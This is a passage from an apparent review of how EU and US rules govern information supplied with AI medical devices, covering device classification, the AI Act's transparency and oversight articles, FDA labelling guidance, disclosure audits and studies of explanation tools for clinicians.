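Most AI software needs no such summary, because the regulation classifies software mainly by the harm that a decision based on its output could cause (Annex VIII, Rule 11).

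| Class | Software under rule 11 | Summary required? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Software that fits none of the other rows | No |
| IIa | Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors bodily processes | No |
| IIb | Informs decisions that could cause serious deterioration or surgery, or monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | No |
| III | Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible deterioration | Yes |

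A literal reading would put many programs in class III, because a program that misses a tumour or a bleed can contribute to a death. The Coordination Group's guidance on software (MDCG 2019-11) narrows the class with a grid. The grid sorts software by how serious the patient's condition is, in three levels, and by whether the output is used to diagnose or treat, to drive the patient's care, or only to inform it. Of the nine combinations, only software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition falls in class III.

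The manufacturers of two stroke programs can therefore have different duties, even if the patient never learns that either program exists. The group puts software that diagnoses acute stroke from images, as a basis for treatment decisions, in class III, so its manufacturer must write a summary. Software that only moves suspected strokes to the front of the queue drives care without making the diagnosis, which suggests class IIb, where no summary is required.

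Even the class III program might not need a patient part, since the patient neither carries it in their body nor operates it. An AI function that controls an implanted nerve stimulator is more likely to need one, because the software takes the class of the implant and the patient lives with the device for years. The two-part summary therefore mostly covers implants, and few patients whose scans AI reads will find one written for them.

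### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act covers AI systems in many sectors, so it uses general terms rather than medical ones. A provider is the party that places an AI system on the market, which for a medical device is the manufacturer. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

The relevant duties apply to high-risk systems. As MDCG explains, a medical AI system is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess the device. Software in class IIa or above therefore qualifies, and ordinary class I software does not. Being high-risk under the AI Act does not raise a product's class under device law, so a class IIa program still needs no two-part summary.

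Device law lets a hospital that builds a program for its own use skip assessment by a notified body if, among other conditions, it does not transfer the program to another legal entity and can show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. MDCG concludes that such a program is not high-risk under the AI Act. Articles 13 and 14 of that Act therefore do not cover the hospital's radiologists, but they should still get suitable instructions because the relevant requirements of Annex I to the device law apply.

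#### Article 13: instructions for deployers

Article 13 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers.

These instructions are closer to the FDA's recommendations for AI devices than to the list in the Medical Device Regulation. They must state the system's accuracy and what could reduce it. When appropriate, they must report performance for particular groups of people and give relevant information about the training, validation and testing data. They must also describe any changes the provider has planned, the computing resources the system needs and the measures for human oversight. For an EU radiologist, the results for particular groups are probably the most useful addition.

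It is less clear whether Article 13 requires an explanation of each result. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. If a program shows only a flag, its provider has little to describe. The provider could still help deployers interpret the output by explaining what a flag means and how often flags are wrong, but this general information would not explain individual results.

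MDCG goes further, saying that manufacturers must ensure that deployers can understand the "logic, limitations, and behaviour" of a device's AI components. If "logic" means the reasons for each output, manufacturers of the many products in McNamara and colleagues' catalogue that offered no support for their predictions would have difficulty complying. But "logic" can also mean how the model works in general, which fits the wording of Article 13 better. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

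#### Article 14: the people who oversee the system

Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for people to oversee the system while it is in use. The people to whom the deployer assigns oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Oversight measures should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

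More human control is not always safer. MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical system, which should not let a person intervene at a critical point if doing so would leave the patient at risk. For software that analyses scans, oversight mostly means that a radiologist has the time, knowledge and authority to disagree with the software. The provider can supply part of the knowledge through its instructions and should advise on training. Time and authority depend on the hospital, which has its own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to competent people and support them.

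### A hospital, its radiologist and a home user

MDCG states that the AI Act does not define "user" and that the Act's term "deployer" cannot be understood as referring to the user in device law.

If a hospital buys a program that marks possible nodules on lung scans, the hospital is the deployer because it uses the program under its authority. It is not a user under device law, which limits users to healthcare professionals and lay persons. Its radiologist is a user but not the deployer, because as an employee she works under the hospital's authority. The hospital probably assigns oversight to her. If she leaves and opens her own practice with the same program, she becomes both deployer and user.

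A woman who checks her heart rhythm at home with an app is a user and a lay person, but not a deployer, because her use is personal and non-professional. Unless somebody else uses the app under their own authority, it has no deployer, and the instructions that Article 13 requires have no obvious reader.

The provider must still supply the information listed in Article 13, because the duty attaches to the system. The result will probably be one document that contains this information and is also easy for a lay person to understand and apply, as section 22 of Annex I requires. These aims conflict, because accuracy metrics and details of the test data are useful to a hospital's purchasing committee but can make it harder for a lay person to find the sentence about when to call an ambulance.

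The answer may change if a clinic gives the same app to its patients and monitors their recordings. The clinic then probably uses the system under its authority, which makes it the deployer, while each patient remains a lay user. The manufacturer therefore has two readers, and a good leaflet for one will not meet the other's needs.

In none of these cases is the person on the scanner table a user or a deployer. (The AI Act's separate provisions on informing affected people and explaining decisions to them are in Articles 26(11) and 86.)

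MDCG does not always keep to its own distinction. It says device law rests on the principle that information for "deployers" must be clear, although device law has no such role. It also says device law requires the training of deployers, whereas the regulation refers to the qualifications of the device user. This matters because a manufacturer could satisfy a deployer by sending a complete technical file to the hospital's IT department, but device law would still require instructions that the radiologist can readily understand.

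### When Articles 13 and 14 will apply

As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 are due to apply from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices or safety components of one. The digital omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set this date. The Parliament and the Council signed the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July.

The delay for devices is one year, although some accounts suggest two. The rule that makes products such as medical devices high-risk was due to apply from 2 August 2027, the date MDCG used. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, gives the old date as 2 August 2026, which was the AI Act's general start date.

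A few devices may have to comply sooner. The AI Act also lists high-risk uses in Annex III, including systems for triaging emergency patients, and the duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027. A triage program can be both a medical device and a listed use. The omnibus requires such a product to follow the device-law assessment procedure, but it does not expressly state which start date applies.

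The omnibus did not change the text of either article. It also left medical devices in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the requirements for high-risk systems apply alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Articles 13 and 14 are not among them. According to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, Parliament's amendments of March 2026 would have moved the laws in Section A to Section B. The final omnibus moved only the law on machinery.

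#### Exceptions for equivalent rules

The omnibus created a way to reduce the duties. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must adopt further rules by 2 August 2027 specifying where product law already gives equivalent or better protection, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice. The Commission may limit Articles 13 and 14, among other provisions, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. Either the Parliament or the Council can block the rules.

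Part of Article 13 could reasonably be limited, because device law already requires instructions on purpose, performance, remaining risks and training, and a manufacturer gains nothing by proving twice that it has included them. Dropping the requirement to give results for particular groups or information about data is harder to defend, because device law has no express equivalent. The MDCG's statement that device law does not explicitly address AI risks also weakens any claim that the two sets of duties are the same.

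#### Products already on the market

Many devices may stay outside Articles 13 and 14 after August 2028. Under the revised Article 111(2), the AI Act's duties apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. The recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, clarify that one lawfully sold unit exempts the whole type and model. A company that first sells a scan-reading program in 2027 could keep selling it to new hospitals in 2030 without the new instructions, as long as it does not change the design significantly.

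MDCG had previously read "placing on the market" more strictly, as referring to each individual product, so a copy sold after the start date would have had to comply however old its design was. The new approach spares manufacturers from reassessing products that have not changed. It also gives them a reason to postpone significant improvements, and under it two similar programs in one radiology department could come with quite different instructions.

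Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design never changes. Many European hospitals are publicly owned, but it is not settled whether they count as public authorities for this purpose.

#### What already applies

Some smaller duties already apply. Providers of systems that interact directly with people, such as symptom-checking chatbots, must ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty applies whatever the device's risk class. Hospitals and manufacturers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level. Before the omnibus, they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding as far as they could.

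The delay does not affect the device-law duties. A manufacturer that sells a class IIa program in the EU today must write instructions in the required language that its intended users readily understand. If those users are lay persons, it must also meet the extra requirements.

### The proposed reform of device law

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the device regulations. The full title of its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) refers to a change to the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. The change would move medical devices from Section A to Section B. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing from before the omnibus became law, the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for AI devices.

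After the move, Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to devices directly, and neither the deployer nor the overseer would be entitled to instructions unless lawmakers wrote that right into device law. The omnibus shows how that might work. It requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for machinery that reflect those for high-risk AI, in time for August 2028. A similar transfer for medical devices could preserve most of Article 13. Lawmakers could also use it to direct those duties to the device-law user, which would remove the mismatch between the radiologist and her hospital.

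The proposal would also relax the classification rules for certain devices, as Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, and this could narrow the duties. A program that dropped from class IIa to class I would usually no longer need a notified body. If it didn't need one, it would not be high-risk under the AI Act, even if medical devices stayed in Section A.

None of this is law yet. *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), a Spanish news report published by Redacción Médica on 25 November, says the Parliament will vote on the reform in December. The Council must also agree. If both institutions adopt the move to Section B and it takes effect before August 2028, Articles 13 and 14 will never have applied directly to devices in that group, and the requirements that replace them will determine what a hospital can demand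 from a manufacturer.

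## Writing the instructions for clinicians

Manufacturers still have to decide what to include in instructions for clinicians. The fullest list of what to include for AI devices is in FDA's non-binding draft guidance of January 2025. FDA gives reasons for only some of the items, but each can prevent a clinician from making a mistake.

### What goes in and what comes out

FDA recommends that the instructions list the equipment that works with the model, the settings for acquiring the data and any steps needed to prepare it. Without this information, a technician may run the program on scans from a machine it was never tested with, and the output will look normal. Data fields with the same name can also record different things. In one of FDA's examples, a hospital and a manufacturer both have a field labelled "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records what patients report. The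 model will then receive a wrong value for some patients, and no one will see an error. The instructions should also explain what happens if an input is lost, because staff can take the absence of an alarm as a sign that the patient is doing well.

An explanation of the output keeps clinicians from reading too much into it. FDA's draft includes a fictional product that uses a ten-second ECG to screen for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart's wall. One of its three possible outputs begins "Presence of Disease X" and recommends further evaluation. In the fictional study, only 55% of patients with this result had the disease, so a doctor who took the opening words literally would be wrong almost half the time. Numerical scores can also be misread, because a score of 0.8 may mean an 80% chance of disease or only that the scan looks more suspicious than most.

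The instructions should also state how much of the work the device automates, so that clinicians know what is left for them to do. A radiologist who believes a triage program has cleared the unflagged scans may read them less carefully.

### The data behind the model

FDA recommends that the instructions state the development data's sources, study sites, number of cases and demographic mix, and how experts settled the correct answers. Most of this information helps a clinician notice when a patient is unlike those whose data were used to train the model. If every training scan came from an adult, a doctor in a children's hospital has reason to be wary of the output, even when it appears certain.

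Clinicians also need to know how experts settled the correct answers the model learned from, because this affects what a negative result means. In the Disease X example, patients count as ill if an ultrasound of the heart shows a wall at least 15 millimetres thick. The model therefore learned to treat hearts with a 13-millimetre wall as healthy, so a negative result should not reassure a cardiologist who is worried about a wall of that thickness in a particular patient.

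The instructions should describe the test data separately, since models tend to do best on data like those they learned from. The fictional software found 87% of the cases in data from the two hospital networks that supplied its training set, and 84% in a later study at five health systems. The drop is small, but a hospital that saw only the first figure could not know how small. FDA also recommends stating the targets that the manufacturer set before the study. A manufacturer that chooses its measure of success afterwards can pick the one that makes its product look best.

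The labelling list does not expressly include the number of cases the software refused to analyse. Elsewhere in the draft, FDA compares two imaginary phone apps for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photographs as poor quality. That app will probably appear more accurate, because some of the rejected photographs were good pictures of difficult cases. FDA wants manufacturers to check for this effect during testing. A doctor choosing between the apps would also need to know their rejection rates.

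### How accurate the device is, and for whom

FDA recommends reporting every accuracy figure with a confidence interval, which is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If a program found 18 of 20 bleeds, its sensitivity was 90%, but the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If it found 900 of 1,000, the sensitivity is the same, but the interval is 88% to 92%. Without the intervals, a hospital might replace a well-tested program with a worse one that happened to do well in a small study.

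Results for subgroups prevent clinicians from applying an average to a patient for whom the device works less well. FDA suggests separate figures by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and the equipment that collected the data. Intervals are even more important for these figures than for the overall result because subgroups are smaller. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders make up 0.3% of the 25,000 patients in the Disease X study, or about 75 people. If a fifth of them had the disease, the reported sensitivity of 83.6% is based on about 15 patients, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 95%. FDA's example has only placeholders for the subgroup intervals, so this figure looks as reliable as the one for white patients.

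An operating point is the threshold at which a score becomes a flag, and some products let the hospital change it. If an administrator raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, the program will miss more bleeds, but radiologists may still rely on the sensitivity stated in the manual. FDA therefore recommends reporting accuracy at each operating point, including for subgroups, and explaining how users can tell which setting is active.

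The instructions should list known limitations, such as a rare form of a disease that hardly appeared in the training data, so that clinicians give less weight to the device's suggestions in those cases. If safe use depends on the hospital monitoring the device's accuracy, the instructions should also explain how to do so. Otherwise a hospital may replace its scanners and not notice that the device has become less accurate.

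### Where the AI Act asks for more or less

The list in Article 13 of the AI Act will bind makers of high-risk devices from August 2028 unless pending reforms change that. The list, reproduced as amended in July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 13*, is broader than FDA's but less exact. *Transparency in healthcare AI* (Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues, 2026) condensed it into 12 headings for a survey. Several of these have no direct counterpart in FDA's list, including cybersecurity, risks to fundamental rights, the system's expected lifetime, the storage of its activity records and planned changes.

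Planned changes matter to clinicians because their experience with a program can go out of date. A radiologist who has learned that it often flags old scars by mistake may keep dismissing its flags after an update has fixed the problem. In the United States, FDA covers such changes in its guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make agreed updates without a new application. In that guidance, FDA also expects the labelling to state that a device has such a plan, according to *The AI in SaMD Trifecta*, a note by the law firm Maynard Nexsen. Almarie and colleagues found a plan reported for only 16.7% of the devices that FDA authorised in 2024.

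The AI Act requires less statistical detail than FDA recommends. Instructions must state the level of accuracy and its metrics, but the Act does not mention confidence intervals, sample sizes, study sites or operating points. It also lets the manufacturer judge first when subgroup results and information about the data are appropriate. Instructions that follow FDA's list will contain most of the technical content needed for Article 13, but a company that writes only for Article 13 could omit much of what FDA recommends.

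### FDA's example of a model card

A manufacturer can summarise all this in a model card. FDA does not require one and says that its example is not a template. The example has sections on the device, its intended use, its performance and limitations, risk management and development. Regulatory status is added when the card appears outside the public summary. FDA based the order and format on research with users, with non-technical readers in mind. For digital cards, it recommends expandable sections.

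The completed card for Disease X is about three pages long. It lists the intended users (healthcare professionals), the four compatible ECG machines and the accuracy figures with their intervals. It includes warnings that a negative result should not rule out further tests in a high-risk patient, and that only a tenth of the people in the data were under 40. It also describes a one-month trial before a hospital uses the software for all its patients, and accuracy checks every six months that trigger an email if the results are out of range. A doctor could get a fair idea of the product from the card in a few minutes.

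But the card leaves out a fact that the doctor needs to interpret a positive result. It gives a positive predictive value of 55.3% without stating that 20% of the patients in the study had the disease. In a clinic where only 2% of patients have it, the same software would have a positive predictive value of about 9%. The accompanying summary does explain this in plain language: among 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill, the software correctly flags 168 and wrongly flags 136. That explanation would arguably be more useful on the card than the lines saying that the company tested usability and cybersecurity in the way FDA recommends.

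The subgroup results are also only in the summary. The card lists having a pacemaker among the study's exclusion criteria, but the indications cover patients over 22 without mentioning pacemakers. FDA does not require manufacturers to repeat information in both the card and the summary, which is reasonable as long as readers have both. If a hospital tapes only the card to the ECG machine, the staff will not see the subgroup results.

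### What is binding: software for diabetic eye disease

For some types of device, FDA has turned part of the list into law. One type is software that examines photographs of the retina for disease, including diabetic retinopathy, which is damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. The regulation, 21 CFR 886.1100, classes this software as a prescription device and sets special controls. It covers Digital Diagnostics' IDx-DR, which FDA cleared in *K203629* (2021), and products from AEYE Health and Eyenuk, whose clearances appear in FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database.

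According to eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, the labelling must include:

- instructions for use, including how to take good images and how the user's actions and training affect performance;
- the type of image, what the device outputs and whether the output is qualitative or quantitative;
- warnings about anything in the taking of the image that affects its quality;
- warnings not to use the device to screen for other diseases, that it gives only a screening diagnosis and does not treat the disease, and that it is critical to advise the patient to get follow-up care;
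- a summary of clinical performance for each output, with confidence intervals;
- a summary of the clinical testing, including the patients and the clinical setting.

The rule also requires the manufacturer to provide a training programme on taking and processing images, and to test how the training affects users' performance. This makes sense because a blurred picture can cause the device to make an error. The warning against screening for other diseases addresses another likely mistake, which is to assume that a negative result for diabetic retinopathy means the eye is healthy.

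The rule does not explicitly require the label to include training data, subgroup results, the degree of automation or operating points. A manufacturer might still have to include some of these under the general duty to give practitioners adequate information for safe use. FDA receives more information than the label must contain. For instance, the manufacturer has to submit clinical data on how much the output varies with the user and the camera, but the label need not report accuracy separately for each camera.

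| Item | FDA draft (recommended) | Retinal software rule (binding) | AI Act, Article 13 (due to bind from August 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes, with compatible equipment | Yes, with advice on image quality | When appropriate |
| Meaning of the output | Yes | Type of output and set warnings | Where applicable |
| Degree of automation | Yes | No | Only through human oversight measures |
| Development data | Yes | No | When appropriate |
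| Validation data | Yes | Patients and clinical setting | When appropriate |
| Accuracy | With confidence intervals | With confidence intervals, for each output | Yes, intervals not mentioned |
| Subgroup results | Yes | No | When appropriate |
| Operating points | Yes | No | No |
| Limitations | All known ones | Set warnings only | Known and foreseeable risks and circumstances |

What the labelling must legally include varies by device type. eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* covers programs that help doctors judge whether a lump or spot on a scan might be cancer. Their labelling must describe situations in which the device may fail, including for certain groups of patients. It must also describe the test data and summarise separate analyses by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. An oncology radiologist is therefore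 entitled to some information that a clinic screening for diabetic eye disease is not. This difference is hard to justify by the reader's needs, since a retinal program could also work less well with some cameras or patients.

### What manufacturers disclose in public

Outsiders seldom see the complete instructions, so they can rarely check how well manufacturers follow these lists. Researchers have mostly examined the public summaries that FDA publishes for most authorised devices. The type of summary depends on how the device reached the market. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* collected 1,227 of these summaries up to July 2025. They average 11 pages and range from 3 to 77.

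These summaries leave out much of what the manufacturer gave FDA. Lui and Wang (2026) point out in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that what a manufacturer submits, what FDA's reviewers evaluate and what the public sees differ, partly because the law protects confidential information. The labelling also differs from the summary. For example, a retinal program's label must give confidence intervals even if its public summary has none. A gap in a summary therefore does not prove that buyers lack the information, or that the manufacturer never collected it.

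#### European products

In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) examined the 14 radiology products in EU risk class IIb that an online catalogue listed in January 2023. They searched the vendors' websites for up to ten minutes each, the EU database Eudamed, and open-access papers with at least one author from the company. For each product, one researcher answered 55 questions, giving one point if the information was fully available, half a point if partly available and none if missing.

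The median score was 29.1%, and the range was 6.4% to 60.9%. All 14 products had at least some public information about their inputs and outputs. Test results were public for ten products, but seven had no public information about their training data. For seven products, the public information included some limit on where or for whom the product was suitable, and for three it included patients who were underrepresented in the data. Only four products were in Eudamed, and their entries contained little information.

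The total score is only a rough guide to what a clinician could learn. It includes questions about data protection, ethics boards and patients' consent to the use of their data, topics that instructions do not normally cover. Products averaged only 16.6% on these ethics questions, which lowered their totals. The score also measures only whether information was present, not whether it was correct.

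Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues (2022) used an earlier version of the survey in *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, and the responses for three medical AI tools scored much higher, at 59%, 67% and 67%. The tools and questions were different and the sample was tiny, so the difference proves little. But it fits the idea that some of the information missing from public documents exists and that companies could disclose it. Business constraints were one of the main obstacles in the pilot.

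The EU is unlikely to close this gap through its two-part summaries, because most AI software is not required to have one. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* notes that Eudamed records whether a device is software but not whether it uses AI.

#### American products

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023. The public summaries omitted the study design for 47% of the devices, the sample size for 53% and the number of study sites for 82%. They described the study participants' demographics for only 31 devices (4.5%).

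Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 people. If 60 of those 300 had the disease and the device found 54 of them, its sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%. Many subgroups in such a study would be too small to give reliable results. Subgroup results for these products may therefore be missing as much because the evidence is lacking as because manufacturers haven't disclosed it.

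Newer summaries seem somewhat better. Almarie and colleagues found that 26 of 168 gave race or ethnicity, though the two audits counted slightly different things.

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked beyond FDA's summaries for trials and publications on every AI device FDA had listed by December 2025. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices*, they could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, one that collects new data according to a plan. Three studies measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. The search relied on automated queries and on trial links in FDA's summaries, so it may have missed some studies. Even so, better labelling rules would not help a doctor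 find out whether patients live longer when a hospital uses a device if nobody has tested that.

*Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, written by developers of several FDA-cleared AI devices, argues that critics who draw on such audits often confuse the rigour of a manufacturer's testing with how much of it is public. The objection is fair, since a summary without a sample size may describe a large and careful study. But it may also describe a poor one, and a hospital that has only the summary cannot tell which.

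None of these audits examined the instructions that buyers receive. Fehr and colleagues state that their results do not represent how transparent vendors are to their customers. To assess those instructions, researchers would have to collect the manuals and compare them with a list such as FDA's. The public documents still matter because a hospital may use them to choose which products to consider before any vendor sends it a manual.

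FDA's draft would make the two kinds of document more alike. It recommends that public summaries describe the model's type and limitations, the size and sources of the development and validation data, the demographics in both, the statistical uncertainty of the predictions and any plan for updates. Manufacturers could still leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

### Whether clinicians will read it

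One objection to these lists is that clinicians may not read a longer manual. A radiologist with forty scans waiting is unlikely to look up the demographic mix of a training set. Each item that lengthens the document also makes it harder to find the sentence that would have prevented a mistake. The AI Act creates the same tension by requiring instructions to be both concise and complete.

The audits cannot settle this, because they counted what manufacturers published, not what anyone read. Spagnolli and colleagues came closer by testing whether people know where to look for information. They surveyed 812 people in the European Economic Area, including 115 healthcare professionals, and showed them the 12 headings based on Article 13. Each participant then received two questions a user might have, from a pool of 24, and chose the heading most likely to contain the answer for each. A wider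 spread of choices across the headings meant that the structure was more ambiguous for that question.

Survey participants had trouble finding some of the information, and the groups differed in what they considered important. The headings could cause some of this trouble. One question was which types of patients are underrepresented in the testing, and the answer could reasonably be under "Performance with specific (groups of) persons" or "Data sets used to train, validate and test the system". The participants were answering a paid online survey and saw only headings, so the study cannot show how often doctors open the instructions at work or whether reading them changes a decision.

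Clinicians seem to want much of this content. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), an interview study from a European network, lists questions that potential users would put to AI vendors. The questions cover the tool's purpose, accuracy, training data, validation and limitations, all of which are on FDA's labelling list. Potential users would also ask what the tool adds to the best existing method, which the list does not directly cover. However, clinicians who want this information before a purchase may not consult it during a shift.

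To support good presentation, FDA cites findings that model cards can increase users' trust and understanding, and that appropriate transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. These are not quite the benefits that matter most, because trust is only useful if the device deserves it in the case at hand. A stronger test would be whether clinicians who had read the card caught more of the device's errors than those who had not.

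The objection about length is strongest against a single document written for all readers. A hospital's purchasing committee needs the study design and subgroup tables once, before it signs a contract. The staff who install the program need the input specifications, and the radiologist needs to know a few limitations and the current operating point. A long manual can serve all of them if each can find their part quickly. Removing the subgroup tables to shorten it would help the radiologist very little and harm the committee.

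Facts that a clinician needs during a case are often better shown on the screen than in the manual. FDA recommends giving information when it is needed, through alerts, displays and reports as well as the manual. The operating point can appear next to each result, and a note that the model's data included few cases of a rare disease can appear when the model suggests that disease. A design measure, where possible, may remove the need for a warning. For example, the imaginary Disease X software shows an error message instead of a result if the ECG recording is not good enough.

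## Explaining a single result to a clinician

A radiologist who knows a program's error rate must still decide whether it is wrong about the scan in front of her. Explanation tools are meant to help with that decision. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether these tools do help.

The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 states, according to The Hospitalist. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some predictions came from systematically biased models.

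With a standard model and its explanations, the clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 points above their baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations accompanied the biased predictions, the loss was 9.1 points (*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, 2026), and the study concluded that the explanations had not repaired the damage. An explanation of a biased prediction ought to be a warning sign, but most clinicians apparently did not read it as one. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that much work remained to develop better explanation tools.

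### How the main methods work

#### Heat maps

The most common heat map in medical imaging is the saliency map. After the model gives its output, software calculates how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would affect that output. It then colours the pixels with the largest effect.

A heat map can expose a gross error. If the red patch covers the hospital's name in the corner of an X-ray, the model has used something unrelated to the lungs. But *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the map shows only which area of the image influenced the output, not what in that area mattered. A patch over the right lung could mean pneumonia, an old scar or a tube. The paper also cites research in which many methods produced maps that did not depend on the model they were supposed to explain. Such maps are not faithful,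 meaning that they do not match what caused the output. A clinician cannot see this, because an unfaithful map can look sensible. And if a program misses a tumour, there is usually no red patch for the radiologist to check.

#### Feature attributions

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is the usual tool for explaining risk scores, which it does by giving each input a share of the result. According to *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation*, the software runs the model on different sets of inputs and averages each input's contribution.

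Suppose a program puts the average patient's risk of returning to hospital within a month at 10%. If it is given only the fact that a patient is 82, it predicts a risk of 18%. If it is given only the fact that she has high blood pressure, it predicts 12%, and if it is given both, 24%. Age adds 8 points when it comes first and 12 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 10 points. Blood pressure adds 2 points when it comes first and 6 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 4 points. Together, the two values account for the 14-point difference between the average risk and hers. With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so the software has to estimate the averages.

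A doctor who sees that blood pressure raised the score can check whether someone typed the reading correctly. But the SHAP values describe only the model's arithmetic. They still add up correctly when the 24% is badly wrong, and they do not show that lowering the patient's blood pressure would lower her risk.

#### Similar past cases

Some models reach their output by comparing parts of a new image with parts of images from their training data. The explanation is then close to how a clinician might reason, for example that a fetus is at 30 weeks because it looks like a 30-week fetus seen before. The clinician can look at both images and reject a poor match, but she cannot easily tell which shared feature the model relied on or whether it matters medically. The training image may also be mislabelled.

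#### Stated confidence

A screen may show a score of 0.8 as "80% confident", which is accurate only if the model is well calibrated. To check calibration, developers collect past cases with scores near 0.8 and count how many outputs were right. If only 60 in 100 were right, the model is overconfident and they should rescale its scores.

Calibrated confidence helps a clinician choose which outputs to check first. But calibration is an average over the test cases, so it may not hold for a patient unlike them, and a high-confidence output can still be wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI help improved diagnosis more with confidence scores than without. In the paper's own experiment, which tested question answering rather than medicine, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that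 pointed to specific evidence in the question had more effect, raising appropriate switching by 12%.

#### Written rationales

A large language model can produce a written explanation of its result. If the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its diagnosis. A radiologist can check a statement such as "the lesion has a bright rim" against the scan, and if there is no bright rim, she has found an error.

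A clinician cannot conclude that a rationale gives the model's actual reason for its diagnosis just because she sees no errors in it. Language models write wrong reasons as fluently as right ones, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges studies finding that such explanations can fail to reflect how the model reached its decision.

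### Effects on trust

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, nurses and physicians rated explanations as important both before and after seeing some. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with SHAP values, though greater acceptance is desirable only if the advice is good.

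In a study by Nicolson and colleagues, nine sonographers and an obstetrics trainee estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with explanations based on similar cases as well. The explanations made participants slightly more confident in their own answers but did not significantly change their trust in the model, which the researchers had expected to increase. Participants' average agreement that they would be comfortable using such software in practice fell from 4.3 before the study to 3.5 after it, on a five-point scale. The researchers suspect that the explanations did not match the way some participants estimate age by eye.

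Clinicians' opinions of an explanation may also have little to do with how they use it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians who received safe and unsafe AI recommendations. The physicians looked longer at the unsafe recommendations, so they seem to have noticed something was odd. They did not look noticeably longer at any of the four types of explanation, and they did not spend more time on the explanations they called useful.

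### Effects on accuracy

#### AI output with and without explanations

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare an AI output that includes the explanation with the same output without it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight made this comparison by having 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its prediction, then with a heat map as well. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used the same three steps for a task outside medicine. Spitzer and colleagues instead gave each format to a different group of radiologists.

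| Experiment | Without AI | With AI output | With output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons, brain scans | 82.5% right | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Nicolson and colleagues, fetal age | 23.5 days' average error | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, non-medical task | 37.0% right | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiology cases | Control group | 5.0 points above control | 12.2 points above control |

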